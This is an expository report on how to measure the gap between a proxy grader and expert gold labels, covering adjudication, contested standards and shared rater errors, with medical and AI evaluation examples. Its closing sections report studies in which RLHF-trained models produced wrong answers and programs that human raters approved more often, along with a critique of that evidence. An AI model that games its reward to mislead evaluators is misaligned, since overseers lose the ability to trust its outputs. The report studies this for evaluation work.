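Calling in a third rater only when the first two disagree gives the same labels as a majority of three, with about a quarter less work. Hiring a senior expert who never made mistakes to settle these disagreements would be worthwhile even at five times the usual fee, because the average cost would still be slightly below that of three ordinary ratings. None of these procedures corrects an error that the first two raters share.

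In the retinal study, a majority vote improved the detection of moderate or worse damage. Individual specialists detected between 74% and 82% of the cases that the panel eventually agreed on, and their majority vote detected 88%, which is about what we would expect if their errors were independent. However, the specialists discussed only the images on which they had disagreed. If all three missed the same damage, the final grade would also be wrong, and the study would overestimate their accuracy.

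Majority votes cause a different problem when there is no single correct answer and the gold label is the average verdict of all qualified physicians. Suppose that 60% of physicians would pass each of a chatbot's answers. The average gold label is 60%, but a majority of three would pass 65% of the answers and a majority of five would pass 68%. If the proxy passes too many answers, the vote makes the gap look 5 or 8 points smaller than it is. For this kind of gold label, the company should average the individual verdicts and leave disputes unresolved.

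Cancer trials routinely have two radiologists read each patient's scans without knowing which treatment the patient received, and a third radiologist adjudicates when they disagree. Beaumont, Iannessi and colleagues (2021), in *Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR) in New Therapeutic Lung Cancer Trials*, analysed six trials with 1,833 patients. The two readers disagreed about whether or when the cancer had progressed in 32.9% of patients. The adjudicator saw both readings and had to endorse one of them, even if both seemed wrong.

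Adjudicators endorsed some readers far more often than others, with rates from 27.7% to 77.8%. A low rate can mean that a reader needs retraining or applies a different standard from the adjudicators. In 74.2% of adjudications, the reviewers considered the disagreement medically justifiable rather than an error. Choosing one reading in such a case produces a single label, but not necessarily a more accurate one. These classifications relied on adjudicators' comments, which varied in quality. Most of the researchers also worked for the company whose software the radiologists used.

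Using one senior adjudicator also brings back the problem of leniency. Based on the HealthBench figures, one physician who settled every dispute would add about 1.5 points to the standard error (the 22.5% disagreement rate times the 6.6-point standard deviation of leniency). The smallest detectable gap would then be at least 4.1 points, and the real minimum is probably higher because leniency matters most in borderline cases.

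Sharing adjudication among several experts reduces this error. *Setting the standard* (Goldmacher, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice in 39 trials of a cancer immunotherapy. Each trial typically had four to ten radiologists, any of whom could be a first reader on one case and the adjudicator on another. Readers also reread some of their earlier cases after a delay, to check their consistency.

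Even a well-run panel can differ systematically from other qualified people. In the same trials, the doctors treating the patients and the central radiologists disagreed on whether the cancer had progressed in 17.7% of 20,908 cases. In about two-thirds of these, only the treating doctors recorded progression, so the share of patients they recorded as progressing was nearly 6 percentage points higher. The treating doctors had clinical information that the radiologists lacked, so the difference does not show which group was right. A company would have to decide which group's judgement its gold label represents.

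### Re-rating and discussion

In a more thorough procedure, raters first rate the items independently. They then see one another's labels and reasons, reconsider the items they disagreed on, and discuss any still in dispute until they agree or reach a time limit. This can correct mistakes that a vote would preserve, as when one specialist points out a tiny haemorrhage that the other two missed.

Krause and colleagues compared the majority vote of three specialists with the consensus the specialists reached after discussion. The two grades differed for 113 of 1,813 images, and the consensus was more severe for 97 of these and less severe for 16. Discussion raised the share of images graded as having any diabetic damage from 14.6% to 18.5%. If the researchers had been measuring a proxy–gold gap, discussion would have moved it by almost 4 percentage points, and more independent votes would not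 have revealed the direction of that change.

The specialists probably corrected real errors. Where their consensus differed from the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, the most common reason was that the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a small bulge in a blood vessel. But the specialists also agreed on more precise boundaries between grades, and said afterwards that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. Their consensus may therefore describe the eye more accurately but be a worse estimate of what an average specialist would say.

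Better labels made improvements in the AI system easier to see. The researchers measured how well an older model and an improved one separated moderate or worse damage from milder cases. The score rose from 0.952 to 0.986 when judged by the majority vote, and from 0.942 to 0.986 when judged by the consensus. The gain was larger under the consensus because the older model had made errors that also appeared in the majority-vote labels or were hidden by them.

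Discussion also gives confident people more influence. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues first watched three sleep technologists argue about recordings of brain activity. The group tended to favour its most dominant members and those who seemed most expert. Moving the discussion to a video call did not solve the problem, so for the main study the researchers hid the experts' identities and had them exchange written reasons.

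Thirty-six experts worked in panels of three, and each panel classified one patient's night of sleep in 30-second segments. After rating independently, the experts took turns reviewing the disputed segments. For every decision, they had to cite a rule from the official guidelines and say whether the recording met its conditions, and they could add a comment. Experts initially disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 segments, and 1,667 of these were still unresolved after each expert had taken a turn. Full agreement rose from 56% to 84% of segments.

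Some of that increase could reflect conformity, because each expert could see how the others had voted. The study had no independent record of the correct sleep stages, and no comparison group whose members reconsidered their ratings alone. The experts trusted the final labels more than their first ones, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. The process also significantly lowered the average proportion of sleep classified as rapid-eye-movement sleep, a measure doctors use in diagnosis. Changes in individual patients ranged from −7.5% to +1.4%.

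Tasks outside medicine provide better evidence of accuracy. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) found in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* that discussion can make crowdworkers' text classifications more accurate. Disagreement that remains after careful discussion may have a different cause, such as conflicting standards.

Discussion is expensive. In the sleep study, one independent pass and one review pass took each expert about three hours and cost $112.50. Written discussion at least avoids having to bring specialists together. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared panels that met in person with panels that worked online at different times. The final grades agreed closely, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. Online panels that used a rubric to grade individual features of the eye reached agreement in fewer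 rounds.

If three physicians agree on a verdict after discussing it, a company that counts their verdicts as three independent ratings will underestimate its standard error. The company should keep the ratings from before the discussion, because they are the only record of how much the physicians disagreed. It should also have a second panel adjudicate some of the same items to learn how reproducible the consensus is.

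### Escalation in an audit of coding tasks

Escalation sends an item for further review when raters disagree or feel unsure. This concentrates the extra effort on hard items, but it misses errors that the raters all make with confidence.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a 2026 audit that used this approach. It examined SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public coding tasks in which AI models' solutions are graded pass or fail by automated tests. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Five experienced software engineers, trained on the types of fault and on difficult cases, reviewed each one and escalated disagreements and uncertain judgements.

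The engineers identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, AI agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review identified 200, or 27.4%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

The two reviews also differed on which faults were common. Tests that are too strict fail correct solutions and make the proxy score too low, while tests that check too little pass incomplete solutions and make it too high. The engineers chose insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. The choice of reviewers could therefore affect both the estimated size and direction of the gap.

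The engineers first formed their own view from the task, the tests and a reference solution, and only then could they read the automated AI analysis. This order keeps the AI from influencing their first judgement and lets a company measure how often people change their minds. OpenAI did not report whether the analysis made the engineers agree more. If it did, they may have agreed because they had better evidence or because all five accepted the same mistake from the analysis.

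Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. If 10% of those were also broken, the engineers' total would rise from 34% to 40%. Checking a random sample of 60 unflagged tasks would have put a useful limit on the share that were broken. If none were broken in the sample, the share among all unflagged tasks would probably be below 5%, which would add at most 3 percentage points to the total.

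### Adjudicating only disagreements with the proxy

Adjudicating only the items on which the proxy and the rater disagree will miss any error they share. A company with a limited budget may choose this approach to save money, since agreement suggests that both are right.

Suppose a proxy marks 1,000 answers as pass or fail, and each answer has a correct label. The proxy wrongly passes 120 answers and wrongly fails 20, so the true gap is 100 answers, or 10 percentage points. One physician rates each answer and makes random mistakes on 10% of them. An infallible panel then adjudicates every answer on which the physician and the proxy disagree.

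| Proxy's verdict | Answers | Physician disagrees, so the panel adjudicates | Physician agrees, so the label stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pass | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Wrong fail | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Correct | 860 | 86 | 774 |
| Total | 1,000 | 212 | 788 |

The panel finds 108 wrong passes and 18 wrong fails, so the company reports a gap of 90 answers, or 9 points. The panel makes no mistakes, but it never sees the 14 answers on which the physician made the same error as the proxy.

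This is still better than using the physician's ratings without adjudication. If 70% of the answers are really correct, the physician's random errors would widen the gap to 14 points. The bias that remains after selective adjudication is smaller but harder to detect. The company could correct for it by dividing 9 by 0.9 if it knew that physicians missed exactly 10% of the proxy's errors, but it cannot get that figure from the adjudicated items.

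The bias grows if the answers that fool the proxy also tend to fool physicians. If the physician missed 40% of the wrong passes instead of 10%, the panel would find only 72 of them, and the reported gap would be 5.4 points. If training made a chatbot's errors more convincing, the reported gap could therefore shrink while the true gap stayed at 10 points.

Medical testing has long had the same problem with a procedure called discrepant resolution. Researchers compare a new test with an existing one and use a third test only where the first two differ. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, advises against using the revised results to calculate accuracy, even if the third test is always right. The procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so it can only raise the new test's apparent accuracy.

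The practice continues in *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, where researchers investigated 62 discrepant results. Afterwards, the new test's agreement with positive results on the comparison tests rose to 95.3%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a safer approach. The laboratory retested disputed samples without knowing the original results, and the researchers reported the retests separately without changing their main figures.

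AI evaluations can have the same flaw. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the people who grade images in a national screening programme. When an image had not gone to adjudication and the algorithm and human grader agreed on its severity, the researchers used their grade as the correct answer. Any error they shared on those images would therefore count as correct for both.

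The remedy is to choose items for adjudication at random, whether or not the rater agreed with the proxy. The adjudicators should not know why they received an item or see the proxy score, which could influence them. If the panel in the example adjudicated 412 randomly chosen answers, the estimated gap would be unbiased, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

The company can get a more precise result from the same number of adjudications by sending the panel all 212 disagreements and a random 200 of the 788 agreements. Each of those 200 counts as 3.94 answers, to represent the agreements left out. On average, the 200 would include about three wrong passes and 0.5 wrong fails, which restores the missing point. The standard error falls to 1.3 points. This design also meets the FDA's condition that some of the agreeing results must go to the third test. The panel should receive all 412 answers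 in random order so that it can't tell which were in dispute.

Alternatively, two physicians can rate every answer independently, and the panel can review only the answers they disagree on. The proxy then doesn't affect which answers the panel sees. If each physician mislabels a random 10% of answers, independently of the other, about 180 answers go to the panel and 1% of the final labels are wrong. With 70% of the answers actually correct, the company would report a gap of 10.4 points, close to the true 10, but it would pay for 1,000 more ratings.

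## Telling rater error from a contested standard

Adjudication makes sense only if a disputed answer has a correct label, as it does when one physician has misread a dose. But if one physician wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, a panel that settles the dispute is choosing between two standards, and its choice affects the proxy–gold gap. An answer is a contested item if informed, careful raters disagree on it because they apply different standards.

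### Facts, rules and opinions

Whether a physician's verdict can be wrong depends on the question. Physicians may get a fact wrong, such as whether a dose matches the official guideline, or misapply a written rule, such as our rule on emergencies. But whether they would want their own patient to receive an answer is a matter of opinion, so two physicians can disagree without either being wrong.

Suppose ten physicians each pass or fail the same 200 answers. All ten pass 100 of the answers, and six of the ten pass each of the other 100. The proxy passes 80% of the 200. If the dissenting votes are errors, all 200 answers should pass, and the gap is 20 percentage points. If the votes instead reflect a contested standard and each answer is scored by the share of physicians who pass it, the average score is also 80%, and the gap is zero.

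| What the question asks about | What a 6–4 split means | Average gold label | Proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opinion | 60% of physicians approve | 80% | 0 points |
| A fact, if the majority is always right | Four physicians made a mistake | 100% | −20 points |
| A fact, if the minority is always right | Six physicians made a mistake | 50% | +30 points |
| A written rule | Some physicians misapplied the rule, or it is unclear | Whatever the rule requires | Between −20 and +30 points |

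Collecting more votes would not help the company choose between these rows. If only four physicians noticed a dangerous drug interaction, that minority could well be right about the fact. If the rule doesn't cover the case, there is no gold label until the company amends the rule.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, use a similar scale. It runs from things anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, to judgements that draw on personal beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. They recommend minimizing disagreement about observable things and preserving it where beliefs matter. A single overall rating makes this difficult, because a score of 60 out of 100 may reflect a dosing error, a misread instruction and a dislike of the tone all at once. Raters can record these separately if each has its own question.

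### Enforcing a rule or surveying beliefs

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that anyone who collects labels should decide in advance whether to enforce one guideline (the prescriptive approach) or survey raters' beliefs (the descriptive approach). Disagreement under the prescriptive approach means that raters have misapplied the guideline or that the guideline needs work. Under the descriptive approach, it may be what the researchers want to measure, and a low kappa does not indicate poor raters.

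They tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts, which three randomly assigned groups of 20 people labelled as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria, using only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

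Detailed guidelines cut disagreement by about three-quarters. Merely telling raters to apply criteria had no such effect, and raters given a short definition tended to disagree about the same posts as raters who gave their personal feelings. A company that asks physicians whether an answer is "clinically acceptable" without defining the term is therefore probably collecting their opinions, even if it believes it is enforcing a standard.

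Raters can also agree closely on a poor rule. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose researchers concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept. Guidelines leave gaps, which raters fill with their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

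### Testing whether an item is contested

A company can start by having the same physician judge the same cases again some weeks later. For yes/no verdicts, the share of disagreement that comes from inconsistency is roughly the rate at which physicians contradict themselves divided by the rate at which they contradict one another. If two physicians differ on 22.5% of cases, as in HealthBench, and each reverses 9% of their own verdicts, inconsistency accounts for about 40% of the disagreement. By the same calculation, it accounts for about four-fifths of the pathologists' disagreement over atypia. But a physician who repeats a verdict may be repeating a mistake, such as accepting a wrong dose learned from an outdated textbook.

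*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) recommends repeating the whole rating exercise, at a later date and with other raters, and demonstrates the method on nine datasets. Repeating the exercise shows whether a result depends on the day or the panel. But it can't replace repeat ratings by the same people. If every physician is unsure about an answer and passes it 60% of the time, each panel will split about 6–4, as it would if 60% of physicians firmly held a standard the answer meets and 40% held one it fails.

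Disputes that remain after discussion, as 37% did in the study of sleep recordings, are more likely to involve different standards, although some may remain because an expert is stubborn. When discussion resolves a dispute, a company can ask each physician who changed their verdict whether they had overlooked something or were persuaded to apply a different standard.

If a rater's background predicts the label, random slips cannot fully explain the disagreement, but error may still contribute to it. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Some of those annotators may have misunderstood the dialect instead of holding a stricter view of toxicity. Failing to find a link is also weak evidence that none exists, because the company may have recorded the wrong characteristics. Borgohain and Mariathas found no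 sign that physicians disagreed more or less often on cases within their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had rated, so they could easily have missed an effect.

Physicians' reasons provide more direct evidence. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guidelines they applied to each item, which most annotation projects don't do. If two physicians cite the same rule but reach opposite verdicts, one of them has probably misapplied it, or its wording is vague. If one cites a rule about completeness and the other a rule about brevity, the company has to decide which rule takes priority. Physicians should write their reasons before they see anyone else's, although they may still be justifying a verdict they reached by instinct.

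### Missing information in HealthBench

A company can also check whether more information ends a dispute. HealthBench provides indirect evidence, since physicians disagreed more than twice as often when the patient's message was unclear. Borgohain and Mariathas include odds ratios in their full comparison, where 1 means the same odds of disagreement as for messages with no uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the patient's message | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
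|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |
| Only the medicine itself is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |

Physicians disagreed about as often on questions that medicine cannot yet answer as on questions with no uncertainty, so medical uncertainty, a common explanation for disagreement between physicians, is probably not the main cause here. The confidence interval is still consistent with a small effect, with disagreement of up to about 16% instead of 13.2%. Physicians may find responses to unanswered questions easy to judge because they can agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

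Missing information could be responsible for about three in ten of the disputes in these cases, even though it explains only about 3% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. The variance explained is small because most cases in every category end in agreement. Physicians are more likely to disagree when a message lacks information, but that isn't enough to predict which of the 3,420 cases they will dispute. The labels also describe the patient's message, while physicians judge a particular answer against a particular criterion, so one unclear message can produce both disputed and undisputed cases.

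Some of the difference may come from the criteria instead. Across the whole dataset, physicians disagreed most about criteria on seeking context (30.0%) and least about those on hedging (19.2%). Unclear messages may have come with context-seeking criteria more often.

To test whether missing information causes the disagreement, a company could write a second version of each unclear message that includes the missing facts, generate answers to both versions, and have two physicians judge each answer. With about 110 answers per version, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disagreement from 28% to 13%. Any disagreement that remained after the facts were added would be more likely to reflect a contested standard.

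### Disagreement as information

In a 2015 article on seven "myths" of human annotation, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty traced disagreement to ambiguous content, underspecified guidelines and differences between annotators. They argued that researchers can learn from all three. Machine-learning researchers have traditionally merged several people's labels into one and treated the differences as noise.

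In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement", because the latter implies that the conflicting views cannot all be valid. She cites work on judging how one sentence relates to another, which found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data. Plank asks researchers to publish every rater's labels and to compare models with the full range of human judgements as well as with a single label. She acknowledges that separating this variation from ordinary mistakes is an unsolved problem.

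Safety ratings show how much the choice of raters can matter. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports judgements of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 people from a range of US ethnic and age groups, each of whom had rated every conversation. The majority verdict differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the majority did in the other 4%.

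A proxy that reproduced the expert labels perfectly would appear to flag too many conversations, by 26 percentage points, if it were measured against the crowd's majority vote. Some of that difference may come from the majority vote, which labels a conversation safe even if 45% of raters find it unsafe. The experts may also have recognized dangers that the crowd missed. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences in belief from rater error and poor task design.

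*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences and not from their errors. The researchers examined two datasets in which people had compared pairs of chatbot answers. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out disputes in which everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more of ten causes to each. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in one dataset and 44% in the other.

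The researchers' method could not really separate rater error from a contested standard. They inferred the causes of disputes from the prompts and answers, and none of their ten causes was a careless or inconsistent rater. The category called "errors", which covered 14% and 24% of the disputes, refers to mistakes in the chatbots' answers that raters may have missed or weighed differently. If a rater clicked the wrong button on a pair of answers that also differed in length, the researchers could have attributed the dispute to length. Repeat ratings would have been a better test. The study does show that careful people can have many plausible reasons to disagree about chatbot answers.

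Others argue that many products need a single standard. Röttger and colleagues point out that a social media company has to apply one content policy to everyone. A written policy at least lets outsiders see and challenge it. Kraus and Kroll object to the view that every response to a subjective question is equally valid, because some ratings always reflect inattention or confusion. The argument is stronger in medicine, where a dangerous dose is still dangerous if 30% of physicians approve it.

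The main objection to enforcing a standard is that whoever chooses it may ignore people who had no part in the decision. This is a good reason to choose it openly, but a survey of opinions still isn't a suitable way to check a dose. The company can decide question by question, enforcing the official guideline on doses and surveying physicians about tone.

### Items with several correct ratings

A single physician can also find two verdicts on the same case reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to ambiguity, when context is missing, or vagueness, when nobody has fully defined the quality being judged. Most rating forms still force the rater to pick one.

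Suppose that 60% of physicians pass an answer and 40% fail it. This could happen in at least two ways:

- 60% think that only a pass is reasonable, and 40% think that only a fail is.
- 20% think that only a pass is reasonable, and 80% would accept either verdict and choose at random.

If the proxy passes the answer, 40% of physicians would object in the first case and nobody would in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish such cases, however many ratings the researchers collect. Researchers can solve this by adding an option such as "either verdict is reasonable" and telling raters when to use it, or by letting raters select every verdict they would accept.

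The gap then becomes a range. If physicians say 70% of answers should pass, 18% should fail and 12% could pass or fail, the pass rate lies between 70% and 82%. A proxy that passes 84% is 2 to 14 points too generous. The company can narrow this to one figure by deciding how to count the 12%, and for emergency advice it might reasonably count them all as failures. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the scores should make this decision, because otherwise raters who are forced to choose will make it in their own ways.

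One study used 11 rating tasks and eight language models to test how forced choices affect the selection of AI judges. In one task, on toxic comments, the ranking based on forced choices put the best judge seventh out of eight. The judge it put first was 30% less consistent with human decisions than the best one. However, the human raters in these datasets had given only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions, based on how the language models behaved, about how often people would have accepted another verdict. The experiment therefore shows how large the problem could be, but doesn't measure its size among human raters.

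A study may not need both forms of rating for the whole sample. In the same experiments, having both for 100 items worked almost as well as having complete information. However, selecting all acceptable verdicts may take raters more effort, and the method does not cover continuous scales such as 0–100.

### The gap when physicians apply different standards

A proxy may be almost as confident on contested items as on others. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5. When raters agreed which of two answers was better, the model's scores for them differed by 1.57 points on average. When some raters strongly preferred one answer and some the other, the scores differed by 1.34 points on average.

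In the medical example, suppose that half of the physicians value thoroughness and rate the chatbot's answers 80 on average, and half value brevity and rate them 70. The proxy's average is 78, so the gap is −2 points by the first standard and +8 by the second. The overall gap of +3 is correct if the gold label is the average verdict of all physicians, but it describes neither group. The overall gap also depends on which physicians take part. If 14 of the 20 happened to value brevity, the expected gap would be +5 points, even though neither the proxy nor the answers had changed.

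An average can also hide changes during training. If the chatbot's answers become longer, the gap might move from −2 to −6 for physicians who value thoroughness and from +8 to +12 for those who value brevity, while the average stays at +3.

The variances from the pilot do not reveal such a split. Two equal groups whose ratings average 10 points apart would produce a leniency variance of 25, as in the pilot, but so could a smooth spread of strict and lenient physicians. Splitting the physicians by their results would be misleading, because if 20 equally lenient physicians each rated 20 answers, the half with the larger gaps would differ from the other half by almost 9 points on average by chance alone. The company should instead ask physicians about their standards before the spot check and group them by their replies.

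#### Reporting a gap for each standard

With ten physicians and 200 ratings in each group, the company could detect a gap as small as about 5 points by either standard, if leniency does not vary within the groups. It would probably detect the gap of +8 but could not distinguish the gap of −2 from zero. It could detect a 7-point difference between the two gaps if the groups rated different answers, or a 5.6-point difference if they rated the same 200, because the proxy's errors on individual answers would then cancel.

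This is the most useful approach when the company has not yet chosen a standard, because it shows who would consider the proxy too generous. It works less well when there are many standards, because dividing the ratings among more groups leaves fewer in each.

#### Comparing distributions

The company can instead compare the range of physicians' ratings with a range predicted by the proxy. If half the physicians give an answer 90 and the other half give it 60, a proxy score of 75 matches their average but doesn't show that they disagree. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues developed to predict a range of scores were better than standard ones at identifying pairs on which people would disagree.

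Comparing distributions answer by answer takes many raters per item, and common measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence don't show whether the proxy is too generous or too strict. They also count raters' mistakes as opinions. If 10% of physicians misread a dose, a proxy that always gets the dose right will score worse than one that predicts their errors. Comparing distributions therefore suits questions of opinion, especially when the company wants its proxy to recognize contested answers.

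#### Choosing one standard

If the chatbot must behave in one way, the company can write a standard for every physician to apply. For example, a rule that urgent advice must appear in the first two sentences would settle one dispute between thoroughness and brevity. Röttger and colleagues observed that disagreement fell by roughly three-quarters when people labelled Twitter posts under clear rules. If such rules reduced both the within-item variance and the leniency variance by three-quarters, 20 physicians rating 400 answers could detect a gap of 3.0 points instead of 4.7, although physicians may not respond to rules as strongly as the Twitter labellers did.

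The resulting gap measures how well the proxy follows the company's rule, so the company should publish the rule with the figure and say who chose it. After physicians have applied the rule, the company can also ask for their own opinion of each answer. If many answers follow the rule but physicians would not want their patients to receive them, the company has reason to reconsider the rule.

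## Errors that raters share

Raters can agree on an answer and all be wrong. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate educational videos. One video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Another 12 raters with the same background would probably have accepted it too.

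If the gold label is the average verdict of all qualified physicians, a mistake they all make is part of the gold label. On questions of fact, that mistake is a bias that averaging does not remove.

Agreement rates don't reveal errors that raters share. Two physicians who agree on 90% of pass/fail verdicts are each right about 95% of the time if their mistakes are independent. But if 10% of the answers contain a flaw that almost every physician misses, the two can agree just as often while each being right only 86% of the time.

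### The effective number of raters

Suppose *K* physicians rate the same answer. Each physician's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two physicians have correlation ρ. The sum of their errors contains *K* variances of σ² and *K*(*K* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *K*² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) / *K*

With independent errors, the average of *n* raters would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth:

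effective number = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

As *K* grows, this approaches 1/ρ.

| Correlation of errors | 3 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The formula describes how well a panel judges a single answer. Averaging over a large enough sample of answers cancels the errors that physicians share if they overrate some answers and underrate others. It does not remove a consistent bias, and the correlation ρ does not reflect that bias, so a company also needs to know the average error. It can measure ρ and the average error only on items whose correct answers it knows.

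Most measurements of ρ come from AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

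Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on three datasets of this kind. These figures are probably too high, because an error shared by most of the 100 annotators would have counted as the correct answer. No comparable figure exists for physicians, so the 0.3 in the table is only an illustration.

Choosing AI judges from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel, the two judges came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate shared errors. But a panel with a low effective number of judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6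 independent votes, yet together they outperformed every individual judge.

### Answers that exploit the raters' weaknesses

A spot check is least reliable when training has produced errors that its raters tend to miss. A reward model trained on human approval learns to reward whatever people approve of, which may include a confident tone or invented evidence that nobody checks. A chatbot trained to score well on that model then produces more of these features. If the physicians in the spot check are also swayed by them, their ratings rise along with the proxy score.

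Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are correct before and after training, and the proxy and the physicians pass all the correct ones. Before training, the proxy passes 40% of the wrong answers and the physicians pass 30%. Training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so these figures rise to 80% and 60%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 70% |
| Answers the proxy passes | 82% | 94% |
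| Answers physicians pass | 79% | 88% |
| Measured gap | 3 points | 6 points |
| True gap | 12 points | 24 points |

The company would conclude that quality had risen by 9 points and that the gap had barely grown. Adding more physicians would only make the company more certain of both conclusions.

Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two tasks. In the first, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could read the passage and the model's argument for its choice. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

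| Task and proxy | Raters' error rate before and after training | Share of wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

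Carelessness does not explain the change, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. But they tended to write a few simple tests, much like the proxy's, and some incorrect programs passed them all. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on testing. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with the proxy's verdicts (0.59) than with the correct ones (0.49). A spot check by these students would have made the proxy look better than it was.

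#### A failed replication

Later work has cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that Wen and colleagues' code cut each passage so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the passage. Neither the model being trained nor the reward model could identify the right answer, so training could reward little except sounding convincing.

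A rerun of one of the two question-answering experiments used the full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy score rose. A second rerun removed the passages again but kept the other changes. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the proxy score rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing passages.

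Chandna and colleagues found that the code had also cut off roughly 30% of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the part with human raters. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional and reflected realistic conditions for human evaluation.

The critique does not undermine the finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong outputs, but it does weaken the claim that standard training causes this. The risk seems greatest when the proxy cannot check what it rewards. For example, a medical reward model cannot check a chatbot's answer if it is given only that answer, without the patient's record or the relevant guideline.

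#### Experts and newer models

Experts also miss errors in AI-written work. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. If the range of 13 to 15 is a count for each error, a majority vote of all 20 physicians would have let all four errors through.

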